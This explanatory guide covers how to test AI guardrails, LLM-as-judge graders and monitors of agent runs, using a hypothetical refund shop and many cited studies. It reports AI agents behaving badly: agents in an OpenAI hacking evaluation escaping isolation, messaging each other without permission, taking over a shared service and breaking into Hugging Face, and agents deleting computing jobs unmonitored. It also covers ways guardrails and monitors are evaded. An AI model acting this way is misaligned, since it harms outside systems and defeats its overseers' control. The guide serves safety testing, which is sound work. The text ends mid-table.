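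IBM's Granite Guardian 3B, the best guardrail in finance, caught 86% of the unsafe finance cases but only 55% of the unsafe code generation cases. Its F1 score of 90.4% in finance implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 4% of the paired harmless cases. As a group, the guardrails tended to miss unsafe cases more than they blocked harmless ones. On social media cases, their precision averaged 70%, but they caught only 48% of the unsafe content.

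Scores also varied within a field. Under Instagram's rules, the average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Upgrades didn't improve the score on every rule. Between the first and fourth generations of Meta's LlamaGuard, the average score on these rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605, but the score for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third generation and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. So the shop should repeat the whole test, rule by rule, when its vendor releases a new version.

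Kang and colleagues also report that small guardrails sometimes beat larger ones, but one of their two examples is weak. The smallest LlamaGuard 3 model beat a larger version, but its average F1 score was 0.485, and random guessing would score about 0.5 on a balanced test.

### Is the guardrail right for the right reason?

A guardrail may block an unsafe draft because of an irrelevant word, then miss the next unsafe draft that lacks the word. *TRACE* checks for this by testing whether a guardrail can point to the passage that makes a text unsafe. It covers 18 guardrails, but only those from three model families give explanations that the researchers could score. The score measures how much the words in an explanation overlap with those in the correct passage. The best of these guardrails, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored only 11.7% for prompts, 13.7% for final answers and 14.9% for the reasoning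 that some models write out before answering.

However, the measure penalizes long explanations. If the correct passage has 10 words and the guardrail's 100-word explanation includes all of them, the overlap score is only 18%. The low figures therefore don't prove that the guardrails found the wrong passages, but they suggest that an employee reviewing a blocked case can't rely on the explanation to find the problem quickly.

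The guardrails were also poor at identifying the type of risk. Among those that name one, scores ranged from 7.7% to 62.3%. Such errors would matter to the shop if it sent suspected data leaks to one team and suspicious refunds to another.

Lek and colleagues used a simpler check. They took 250 safe answers and paired each once with a safe question and once with an unsafe one. The guardrail was meant to judge the answer, so its verdict should have stayed the same. Qwen3Guard called the answers unsafe 42 percentage points more often when the question was unsafe, and WildGuard did so 31 points more often. The difference was 6 points for LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, and close to zero for two guardrails that use separate instructions for questions and answers. The shop could run the same check by pairing a correct refund draft with a polite message and then with an abusive one.

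### Can staff trust the confidence score?

Many guardrails also give a probability that a case is unsafe. These probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% are unsafe. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the tester groups the verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. If a guardrail is 95% confident in 100 verdicts and 80 of them are correct, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

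A guardrail can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard 8B ranked cases best but had an average calibration error of 0.138, compared with 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard, the lowest of the 13 guardrails. LLaDA-Guard's error still ranged from 0.019 to 0.160 across seven datasets. Qwen3Guard also made substantially more confident errors, which are wrong verdicts with a confidence above 90%.

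Confident errors are especially harmful in a system that sends only doubtful cases to people. In the scheme Bhavsar suggests, staff review drafts that score between roughly 0.15 and 0.85, so an unsafe draft that scores 0.05 goes to the customer without review.

Calibration also depends on how common unsafe cases are. LLaDA-Guard's probabilities assume that safe and unsafe cases are equally common, so a score of 90% means that the text fits the "unsafe" label nine times as well as the "safe" one. In the shop, where 1 draft in 1,000 is unsafe, that score raises the odds that a draft is unsafe from 1:999 to 9:999, which is still less than a 1% chance. A draft would need a score of 99.9% to be as likely unsafe as safe. Lek and colleagues used a standard threshold of 50% in their comparison because, they note, operators often don't know the true share of unsafe cases. The shop can estimate the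 share by having people label a large random sample of drafts.

### What happens when the traffic changes?

These figures apply to cases like those in the test. When live traffic differs from those cases, researchers call it distribution shift. For example, the shop might start selling furniture, receive its first messages in Polish, or get a wave of returned presents in January. Any of these could change the guardrail's error rates, even if the software stays the same.

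The direct remedy is to label a fresh sample of live drafts, but some companies have promised customers that no employee will read their data. In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to estimate whether a guardrail's verdicts are correct without anyone reading the traffic. A second model, trained on public datasets with known answers, receives the text and the guardrail's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. They held out each of 13 datasets in turn to imitate unfamiliar traffic.

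Averaged over the datasets in this collection, the three guardrails tested missed between 46% and 59% of unsafe cases and blocked between 6% and 10% of harmless ones. Trusting every verdict from the weakest guardrail would have been correct 58% of the time, while the best second model correctly judged whether those verdicts were right 84% of the time. The gain was smaller for better guardrails, and there was no gain on some datasets.

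The method is much better at ranking verdicts than at measuring error rates. Depending on the guardrail, Faulkner and colleagues could use it to select the most trustworthy 24% to 36% of verdicts, of which at most 10% were wrong. But its estimated probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average even in the best case, and the researchers warn against reading them as the guardrail's accuracy in production.

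Even the ranking might be of limited use to the refund shop, where only about 1% of verdicts are wrong. If the ranking held up on such traffic, the shop could use it to choose which drafts to review first, but would still need the seeded test.

### How many false alarms do developers report from live systems?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published production figures for classifiers that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computing required by 23.7%. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its successor had refused 0.05% of harmless queries during one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and required about 1% more computing.

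Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the announcement of the first version, described the increase in refusals as not statistically significant. Chance could explain an increase of that size in the sample, but this doesn't show that the classifiers caused no extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the second version, says that the first version's refusal rate and computing costs made it less practical to deploy.

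Most of the reduction in computation comes from checking in two stages. A small first classifier screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate one. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because a flagged conversation gets a second check instead of a refusal. In the refund shop, a first stage that flagged 5% of harmless drafts would pass on about 500 a day. If the second stage cleared 98% of them, only ten customers a day would have to wait for staff, compared with 100 now. The first stage's threshold still has to be strict enough to catch harmful conversations, because any it misses never reach the second.

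The shop shouldn't use 0.05% as a target for its own guardrail. Anthropic's classifiers screen for a narrow range of topics that few customers come near, whereas every message to the refund assistant is about refunds, and many are close to the limits of the policy.

Developers can publish such figures fairly easily because, when harm is rare, nearly every block is a false alarm. The shop's log shows that the guardrail blocks 1.09% of drafts, which is a good estimate of its 1% false-alarm rate. The log gives no comparable estimate of the miss rate, so a low refusal rate in production shows that the guardrail rarely blocks harmless drafts, but not how often it misses harmful ones.

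### People who adapt to the guardrail

A fixed set of test cases overstates how well a guardrail protects against people who try to get around it, because a determined person who is blocked will try something else. To measure the difference, Kang and colleagues took unsafe cases that five leading guardrails had all caught and adapted them to avoid detection. The miss rate rose from zero to between 19.8% and 92.8%, depending on the guardrail, when averaged across the fields.

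The interval for the miss rate does not account for this, because it is calculated as if each unsafe draft were an independent draw. A customer who finds a gap in the refund shop's guardrail can use it again and tell others. The miss rate for those requests could then be close to 100%, even if the guardrail still catches 95% of the seeded drafts.

The shop therefore also needs adaptive testing, in which people see the guardrail's verdicts and change their approach in response. Anthropic reports more than 1,700 hours of such testing for its second version, with 198,000 attempts and one high-risk vulnerability. It expresses this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which is not a miss rate because the attempts build on one another and the number depends on the testers' skill and on what counts as success. The conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* states that no attack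 got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give, which would still be true if an attack had worked for five of the eight.

Independent teams should also run adaptive tests, because in its own tests the developer chooses the testers, the time limit and the definition of success. The refund shop could give an outside team a copy of its system that can't pay out money and a fixed number of hours to test it. The team would report how long it took to find the first gap, how many different gaps it found and which rules they affected. After closing the gaps, the shop should bring in new testers, because a guardrail that blocks the reported cases may still let through close variants.

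## How do you test an automated judge?

Before each release, the refund shop runs the new version of its assistant on 2,000 test requests. Reading all the results would take too long, so a language model grades them. This judge receives the conversation, the order record and a rubric (a written description of a good answer), and returns "pass" or "fail". The shop records the share of passes in the test report as the quality score and releases the new version if the score is at least 90%.

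Every mistake the judge makes goes into that score. Suppose 92% of the answers are really good, and the judge passes 95% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. The reported score is

0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.898

or 89.8%, and the shop holds back a version that it should have released. Then the supplier updates the judge's model, and the judge starts to pass 60% of the bad answers. The score rises to 92.2% and the shop releases the assistant, which is exactly the same as before. Nothing in the report reveals that only the judge has changed.

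The second score happens to be almost right because the updated judge wrongly passes about as many answers (4.8% of the total) as it wrongly fails (4.6%). But the updated judge is much worse at detecting a decline. If the share of good answers fell from 92% to 82%, the score would drop by 6.5 points with the old judge and by only 3.5 with the updated one. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) derives the general rule that the difference between two scores equals the true difference in quality multiplied by Youden's J, which is the share of good answers the judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. J is 0.65 for the old judge and 0.35 for the updated one.

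### Comparing the judge with people

To find out how often the judge is wrong, the shop needs answers that people have graded. *AI Evals* recommends labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure. The shop can put 10% to 20% of them in the judge's prompt as examples and use another 40% to 45% to improve the prompt. It should set the rest aside for a final test, which should include 30 to 50 good answers and as many bad ones. That is enough to expose a poor judge but not to measure its error rate precisely. If the judge passes 12 of 40 bad answers, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 18% to 45%.

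A judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. The shop's judge has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and its specificity falls to 40% after the update. Some guides count a failure as the "positive" result, which swaps the two terms. *AI Evals* does this, so its "true positive rate" is the share of bad answers the judge catches.

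Many reports give only the share of cases in which the judge and the people agree. When most answers are good, this figure makes the judge look better than it is. The table compares three judges on 1,000 answers, of which 920 are good.

| Judge | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 874 of 920 | 24 of 80 | 93.0% | 0.58 |
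| After the update | 874 of 920 | 48 of 80 | 90.6% | 0.35 |
| Passes everything | 920 of 920 | 80 of 80 | 92.0% | 0 |

A judge that passes everything agrees with people more often than the updated judge does. But its Cohen's kappa is zero, because that measure, which is also used to compare two human labellers, corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Before the update, people pass 92% of the answers and the judge passes 89.8%. Two graders who passed answers at random at those rates would agree on 83.4% of them (0.92 × 0.898 + 0.08 × 0.102). The people and the judge agree on 93.0%, so kappa is (0.930 − 0.834) / (1 − 0.834), or about 0.58.

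Kappa depends on the mix of cases, as it does with human labellers. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad answers, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.65. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix, and the shop also needs them to correct its score.

### Correcting the reported score

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The reported rate is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the remaining share times the judge's miss rate. Solving for the true rate gives

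true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Before the update, this is (0.898 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.598 / 0.65, or 92%. After the update, it is (0.922 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.322 / 0.35, which is also 92%. But the shop has to measure the updated judge again. If it put the new score into the formula with the old specificity of 70%, it would get 95.7%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 92.2%.

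The denominator is Youden's J. When it is close to zero, the judge passes bad answers nearly as often as good ones, and the formula greatly magnifies small errors. A one-point error in the reported rate becomes 1.5 points with the old judge, 2.9 with the updated one, and 10 with a judge whose J is 0.1.

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin on either side of the corrected rate is

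1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/k + t² × g(1 − g)/m) / (g + b − 1)

where r is the reported rate, t the corrected rate, g the sensitivity, b the specificity, n the number of answers the judge graded, and k and m the numbers of labelled bad and good answers. If the shop labels 100 of each, the margin is about 6.5 points before the update and 12 after it. A margin that ignored the judge's errors would be only 1.3 points. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such narrow intervals almost never contained the true rate, while their own contained it about 95% of the time.

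Most of the 6.5-point margin comes from uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity, because most of the answers are good. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels gives about 156 good and 44 bad answers, which would reduce the margin to 5.5 points. A team that mainly wants to know the judge's miss rate should label more bad answers instead.

The shop could also have staff grade 200 random answers and use those labels without a judge. The margin of error would be about 3.8 points, which is smaller than it would be with the judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and human grading alone was more precise in every case. On a different benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough as a judge to give a more precise estimate than human grading alone. The judge is useful to the shop mainly if one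 set of labels can be reused for many releases.

### Comparing two versions

Reusing the labels is safe only if the judge makes the same mistakes on every version. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when it doesn't. Two judges graded the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points.

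The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. That was a clear warning, but the signs were much weaker in mathematics, where the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen even though the two models were practically equal.

Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which starts with the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's scores on the unlabelled and the labelled answers. The adjustment shrinks as the judge becomes less reliable, so a useless judge does little damage. PPI++ still overstated Gemma's lead in biology, at about 14 points. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this type are biased if the share of good answers differs between the labelled set and the test. The shop can use PPI++ and still meet this objection by labelling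 a random sample of answers from each version it wants to compare, but it then loses much of the saving.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, separately for each model, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models.

### Planting defects in good answers

Software developers test their tests by mutation: they put small bugs into a working program on purpose and see whether a test fails. If every test still passes, the tests are too weak. The shop can check its judge in the same way. It takes conversations that staff have graded as good and changes one thing in each:

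- The reply promises $42 when the customer paid $24.
- The assistant confirms the refund before the payment tool reports success.
- The reply gives the wrong deadline for returns.

The judge should now fail each changed version. Staff don't have to grade these versions from scratch, because adding a real defect to a good answer makes it a bad one.

MAWILE, a tool from the research company Megagon Labs, automates this by having one language model plant the defects and a second check that they are real. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (*MAWILE*, 2026) used it to test three judges that graded solutions to school mathematics problems. The judges graded 90% to 98% of the original solutions correctly but detected only 9% to 68% of the planted defects. Gemma 3 4B was the extreme case, at about 90% and about 10%. Judges can probably score well on ordinary solutions because most are clearly right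 or clearly wrong.

The more accurate judges also detected more defects, so accuracy was still informative. But the detection rate depended heavily on which model planted the defects. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 49% of those planted by one model and 68% of those planted by another. The shop should therefore use these rates to compare judges on the same set of defects. It shouldn't use them as the specificity in the Rogan-Gladen formula, because planted defects may be easier or harder to detect than the assistant's real mistakes.

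Planting defects is harder when the judge grades a whole run of an agent. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool, from the research organisation RAND, that edits records of agents' actions so that the actions break a rule. Human reviewers had to rework 14 of the 16 edited records before the test could use them. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged 11 of the 16 correctly, while three other judges each got 14 right. With so few records, that difference could easily be due to chance.

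### Changing what should not matter

The opposite test changes something irrelevant and checks that the verdict stays the same. The tester can add blank lines, reword a reply without changing its meaning, or swap the order of two answers that the judge compares. This test needs no human labels, but someone has to check that the change is irrelevant. If the rubric rewards detailed answers, for example, a shorter version may deserve a lower grade.

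A judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same item, so the tester should first submit the same item several times. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models on items chosen because they were likely to produce uncertain verdicts. The models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question, added random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. The figure would probably be lower on ordinary items.

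A judge that gives the same verdict when a test is repeated can still react to irrelevant changes. When Hassell and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B compare pairs of answers, it changed less than 0.5% of its verdicts when the comparisons were repeated, but 14% to 16% after changes that preserved the meaning. In another test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded conversations on a scale from 1 to 10. Reordering the criteria in the rubric changed 15.9% of its grades by more than a point, including one that fell from 9.5 to 2.0, compared with 4.0% when the test was simply repeated.

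Judges that grade safety matter most, because companies use their verdicts to decide whether a model is safe. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gave 11 judges pairs of replies that were identical except for an added apology, and asked which was safer. The right answer was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic reply almost every time. When the judges compared replies from two different models, an apology had a smaller effect, shifting GPT-4 Turbo's results by 15 percentage points. In that comparison, the order of the replies had the largest effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, and length had almost none. Judges that agreed more with people were not consistently less affected by these features.

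Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer judges have similar gaps. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added fixed pieces of text before or after 600 replies, half of them harmful and half of them refusals. Most of the eight judges barely reacted. But one added text made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Another made Llama Guard 4, which companies use as a live guardrail, change 12.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed more than 1.2%, which is less than it changes when it judges the same replies again.

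Asking GPT-4o-mini three times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped, since it still changed 18.2% of the verdicts. A stricter grading prompt, which told the model to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content, cut the figure to 1.7%.

Changes of style can affect a judge even when nobody is trying to fool it. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite replies as stories, which raised the miss rates of three safety judges by 12 to 24 percentage points. Rewriting the replies as bullet points made all the judges slightly more accurate. The shop should repeat its tests if its assistant's writing style changes.

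A judge that can hold a conversation may also change its verdict when challenged. In *Jagged Judges*, the models changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts when someone kept objecting with scripted arguments, and 62% to 91% when another language model adapted its arguments to their replies. Most of these changes made a correct verdict wrong. A judge for release decisions should give its verdict once, and neither the assistant nor its developers should be able to argue with it.

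### Do judges prefer their own answers?

The shop's judge may run on the same model as the assistant it grades. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether this matters, using programming tasks where a computer can check every requirement. It measured how often judges marked failed requirements as met. Most of the 12 judges made this mistake more often with their own answers. GPT-5 made it 20 times as often with its own answers as with those from unrelated models. But GPT-5 judged 97% of all the requirements correctly, so the ratio probably compares two small error rates.

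On a set of medical conversations, the same bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. This test had no certain right answers, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges instead. Some judges, including two Llama models, were harsher on their own answers. In a separate test with objective requirements, a panel of five judges from different companies was less biased than its members, but some bias remained.

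It is hard to prove that a judge is biased towards its own answers, because they may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that simple score comparisons confuse this bias with a real difference in quality, and instead measures the bias against more reliable reference verdicts. Pombal and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only failed requirements.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models grade sets of story requirements. Models had selected each set from a shared list, so the wording gave no clue to which model had chosen it. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. Judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

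These results are compatible if judges partly recognise their own style, which Pombal and colleagues also found. Hiding the author's name is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough for ordinary text. *AI Evals* says it is usually fine to use the same model for both jobs if the judge makes narrow pass-or-fail decisions and agrees with human labels. The shop can check by having the judge grade answers with equally serious defects from the judge's own model and from another one. If the judge passes its own model's answers more often, the shop should change the judge.

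### What if the people disagree?

People's labels are inconsistent too, which limits what the correction can achieve. Lee and colleagues assume that people have already settled their disagreements, and treat the agreed labels as correct.

Suppose the shop's staff wrongly mark 2% of good answers as bad. In 1,000 answers, about 18 good ones are then counted with the 80 bad ones. The judge passes most of these 18, so its miss rate appears to be 42% when it is really 30%. The Rogan-Gladen formula then estimates that 90.2% of answers are good, which is exactly the share that the staff would pass, so the estimate includes their mistakes.

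This is a reason to improve the labels, because without them the shop could assess the judge's accuracy only from the judge's own output. Tests with planted defects or irrelevant changes also help, since the expected result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But Hassell and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could pass both kinds of test and still consistently apply the wrong standard.

*AI Evals* advises most small and medium-sized companies to let one expert decide what counts as a good answer. Even then, the standard can shift as people read more answers. Staff at the shop might realise only after fifty conversations that a correct refund can still leave a customer waiting for no reason. They would then have to add a rule to the rubric and relabel the earlier cases it affects.

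## How do you test a monitor that watches an agent at work?

A monitor has to assess a run, the whole sequence of actions an agent takes on a task, while it is still going on. Suppose the refund shop lets its assistant clear a backlog overnight, in a single run of 300 lookups, drafts and payments. A customer paid $60 for a kettle, and the assistant refunds $40 for it three times. Each refund is below the price, within the deadline and sent to the right account, so the guardrail passes all three. The shop has now paid back $120 for a $60 kettle, which a monitor can detect only by looking at the refunds together.

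Long runs are also hard to test before release. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a think tank analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Anthropic gave the model a 24-hour review before employees could use it widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use.

You can test a monitor with seeded runs, which are recordings of real runs with harmful actions added. The tester notes which actions in each run are harmful and when the first takes effect, then measures the monitor's miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay before the alert.

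### Scoring the step or the run

Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, a tenth of the guardrail's 1% false-alarm rate. Because it checks every action, it will raise at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.999^300, or 26%, of harmless runs of 300 actions.

Repetition can also reduce misses. Suppose a bad run contains four harmful actions and the monitor has a 50% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, it might miss all four in only 6% of runs (0.5^4). But if the monitor has a blind spot for this type of action, it could miss all four in half of the runs. The shop therefore can't calculate the miss rate for runs from the miss rate for actions, and has to count missed runs directly. The results for single actions still help show what the monitor overlooks.

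Test runs should be as long as real ones. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Mythos Preview, a monitor that reads both an agent's instructions and its output flagged 87% of the trials on a difficult benchmark with 20 cases. The rate fell to 63% when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless activity (roughly 150,000 words) before each case, and to 32% when it added another 200,000 tokens after the case. Anthropic considers this last version less realistic because its live monitor checks a run many times along the way. On Anthropic's own test set, the monitor caught 87% of cases with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens in front. Length therefore matters more for some cases than for others, and the shop should plant harmful actions early, in the middle and late in its 300-action runs.

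### What an average detection rate hides

Anthropic also tested the monitoring it used for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, it ran 40 simulated cases through the monitoring ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 cases every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time.

Axios also reports that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour, which matches the share of cases that the monitoring caught at least once. It can't be the average over these 400 trials, because even if the monitoring caught each of the 12 intermediate cases nine times out of ten, the average would be (80 + 108) / 400, or 47%.

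Two monitors with the same average detection rate can fail in different ways. Suppose one monitor catches each of 40 cases half the time, and another always catches 20 of them and never catches the rest. Both have an average detection rate of 50%. If an agent repeats the same harmful action in five separate runs, the first monitor misses all five about 3% of the time, while the second misses all five in half of the cases. Checking every run twice would raise the first monitor's detection rate to 75% but wouldn't help the second, which needs a different method for the cases it never catches. A test report should therefore give the number of cases that the monitor caught always, sometimes and never.

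Repeating each of the 40 cases ten times also provides less evidence than 400 independent trials would. If 400 independent trials had a detection rate of 50%, the 95% interval would be 45% to 55%. The interval for the share of the 40 cases that the monitor never caught is wider, from 35% to 65%. The monitor might also catch a few of those cases if they were repeated more times, since a monitor with a 20% chance of catching a case will miss it ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

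Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which also covers Opus 4.6, contains much higher detection rates from what the company calls an early pilot evaluation:

| Test runs | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic runs with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simple runs from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Runs from other outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
| Real runs, edited by hand | 5 | 100% |

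These rates probably differ from the ones in Axios mostly because the cases differ in difficulty. As with judges, the shop should compare two monitors only on the same set of cases.

### From a flag to a person

Anthropic monitors its internal coding agents by reviewing their work after it is done, and a flag must pass through several stages before a person sees it. In February 2026, the monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. The pilot evaluation covered the monitor but not the second model, and Anthropic acknowledged in its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 that it had not tested its monitors end to end.

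By April, Anthropic had tested the later stages by planting five bad transcripts in a day's traffic. The system brought four of them to the researchers' attention, but with only five transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 38% to 96%. In real use, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the later stages dropped them, probably because they focus on other risks. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how this affects detection.

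The chance that a person sees a bad run is roughly

share of runs monitored × share flagged × share of flags that reach a person

If the refund shop monitors 90% of runs, flags 95% of the bad runs it monitors and passes 80% of those flags to staff, staff see only 68% of all bad runs. A report that gives only the 95% figure leaves out most of the bad runs that staff never see.

Sampling can reduce the first factor sharply. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's summary, lists a sampling rate of 25% for consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% for other internal traffic with signs of tool use. If the sampling is random, a run with ten such actions has a 94% chance of being checked at least once at the higher rate and a 2% chance at the lower one. The summary also describes an agent that deleted many jobs while working entirely unmonitored, which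 employees noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Outside testers can find gaps that a developer overlooks. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, which also found new weaknesses.

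### Counting a late alert as a miss

A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticises the company because an incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The shop should set a deadline for each type of harm and count any later alert as a miss. For duplicate refunds, the deadline might be the third payment. If the monitor raises an alert in 36 of 40 seeded runs but meets the deadline in only 24, its useful detection rate is 60%, not the 90% given by the usual measure, which includes late alerts. The shop should also report the longest delays, because an average may not reveal that the assistant kept paying all night in a few runs.

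### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models in an environment that was meant to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had several warnings:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | Agents keep access to the channel |
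| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about suspicious network activity | Staff trace it to the hacking evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of a shared service, and staff find that agents had taken control of it | Staff take the service offline and repair it, and evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
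| 19 July | A security tool raises another alert | Staff begin stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. It was correct, and staff traced it to its source, so it would count as a success in a test of detection alone. But the people on call let the run continue, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the communication between agents was. The alert may have been easier to dismiss because a hacking evaluation is supposed to produce suspicious activity.

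Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents later escaped by a different route. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What can a replay prove?

In replay testing, a developer feeds the recorded activity from a past incident to a newer monitor to see whether and when it raises an alert. For a fair test, the developer fixes the monitor's version and alert threshold beforehand, then supplies the events in their original order so that the monitor judges each point using only what had happened by then. The developer then compares the time of the first alert with the time of the first serious harm.

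OpenAI replayed some of the recorded runs through a system called auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before they take effect. In these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which examines agents' written-out reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it does not describe how it tested this claim.

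A successful replay is good evidence that the monitor can recognise that incident in real data, including irrelevant activity that a synthetic test might lack. It is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because the developer knows what happened and may have adjusted the monitor to detect it, even unintentionally. OpenAI says that hindsight improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour in old records. A better test would use a monitor whose settings the developer fixed before the incident.

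A single incident also proves little about a detection rate, because one success in one attempt gives a 95% interval from about 21% to 100%. OpenAI had METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, review the agents' behaviour, but the claim about the monitor is OpenAI's own.

Replaying only the incident doesn't show how often a monitor raises false alarms. A monitor that pages staff every hour would also have paged them more than a day before the break-in. So the refund shop should replay a month of ordinary nights too and count the alerts. If its monitor detects the duplicate refunds but raises 20 false alarms a night, staff will probably stop taking its alerts seriously. *Risk Report* describes this effect at Anthropic, where employees approve agents' commands with little caution because almost none of the commands they review are malicious.

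Finally, a replay can't show how people would have responded to the alert. OpenAI's claim implies more than a day's warning, and in June its staff had two weeks.

### Pause unless the alert is false

OpenAI has since changed what staff must do when an alert arrives. Its monitoring system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't prove within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

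Under the new rule, staff need proof that an alert is false to let a run continue. On 27 June, they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The alert was real, so they could not have had that proof. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause about half an hour after the alert. The actual pause came five and a half hours after it, and in the meantime agents gained further control of OpenAI's own systems.

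The rule still depends on people to judge what counts as conclusive. Unnecessary pauses waste time and computing power, which puts pressure on staff to find an innocent explanation. Even after someone decides to pause an agent, halting it takes time.

### Testing the response with unannounced drills

The refund shop adopts the same rule for its overnight runs. To test it, a manager starts a seeded run in a copy of the system that can't pay out money, without telling the staff on call. The monitor should raise an alert, the alert should reach the right person, and that person should pause the run. The manager records the time of each step and steps in if someone is about to contact customers or the bank.

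The shop runs 12 drills over a year, some of them at night and on holidays. The results are invented:

| Step | Drills that got this far |
|---|---|
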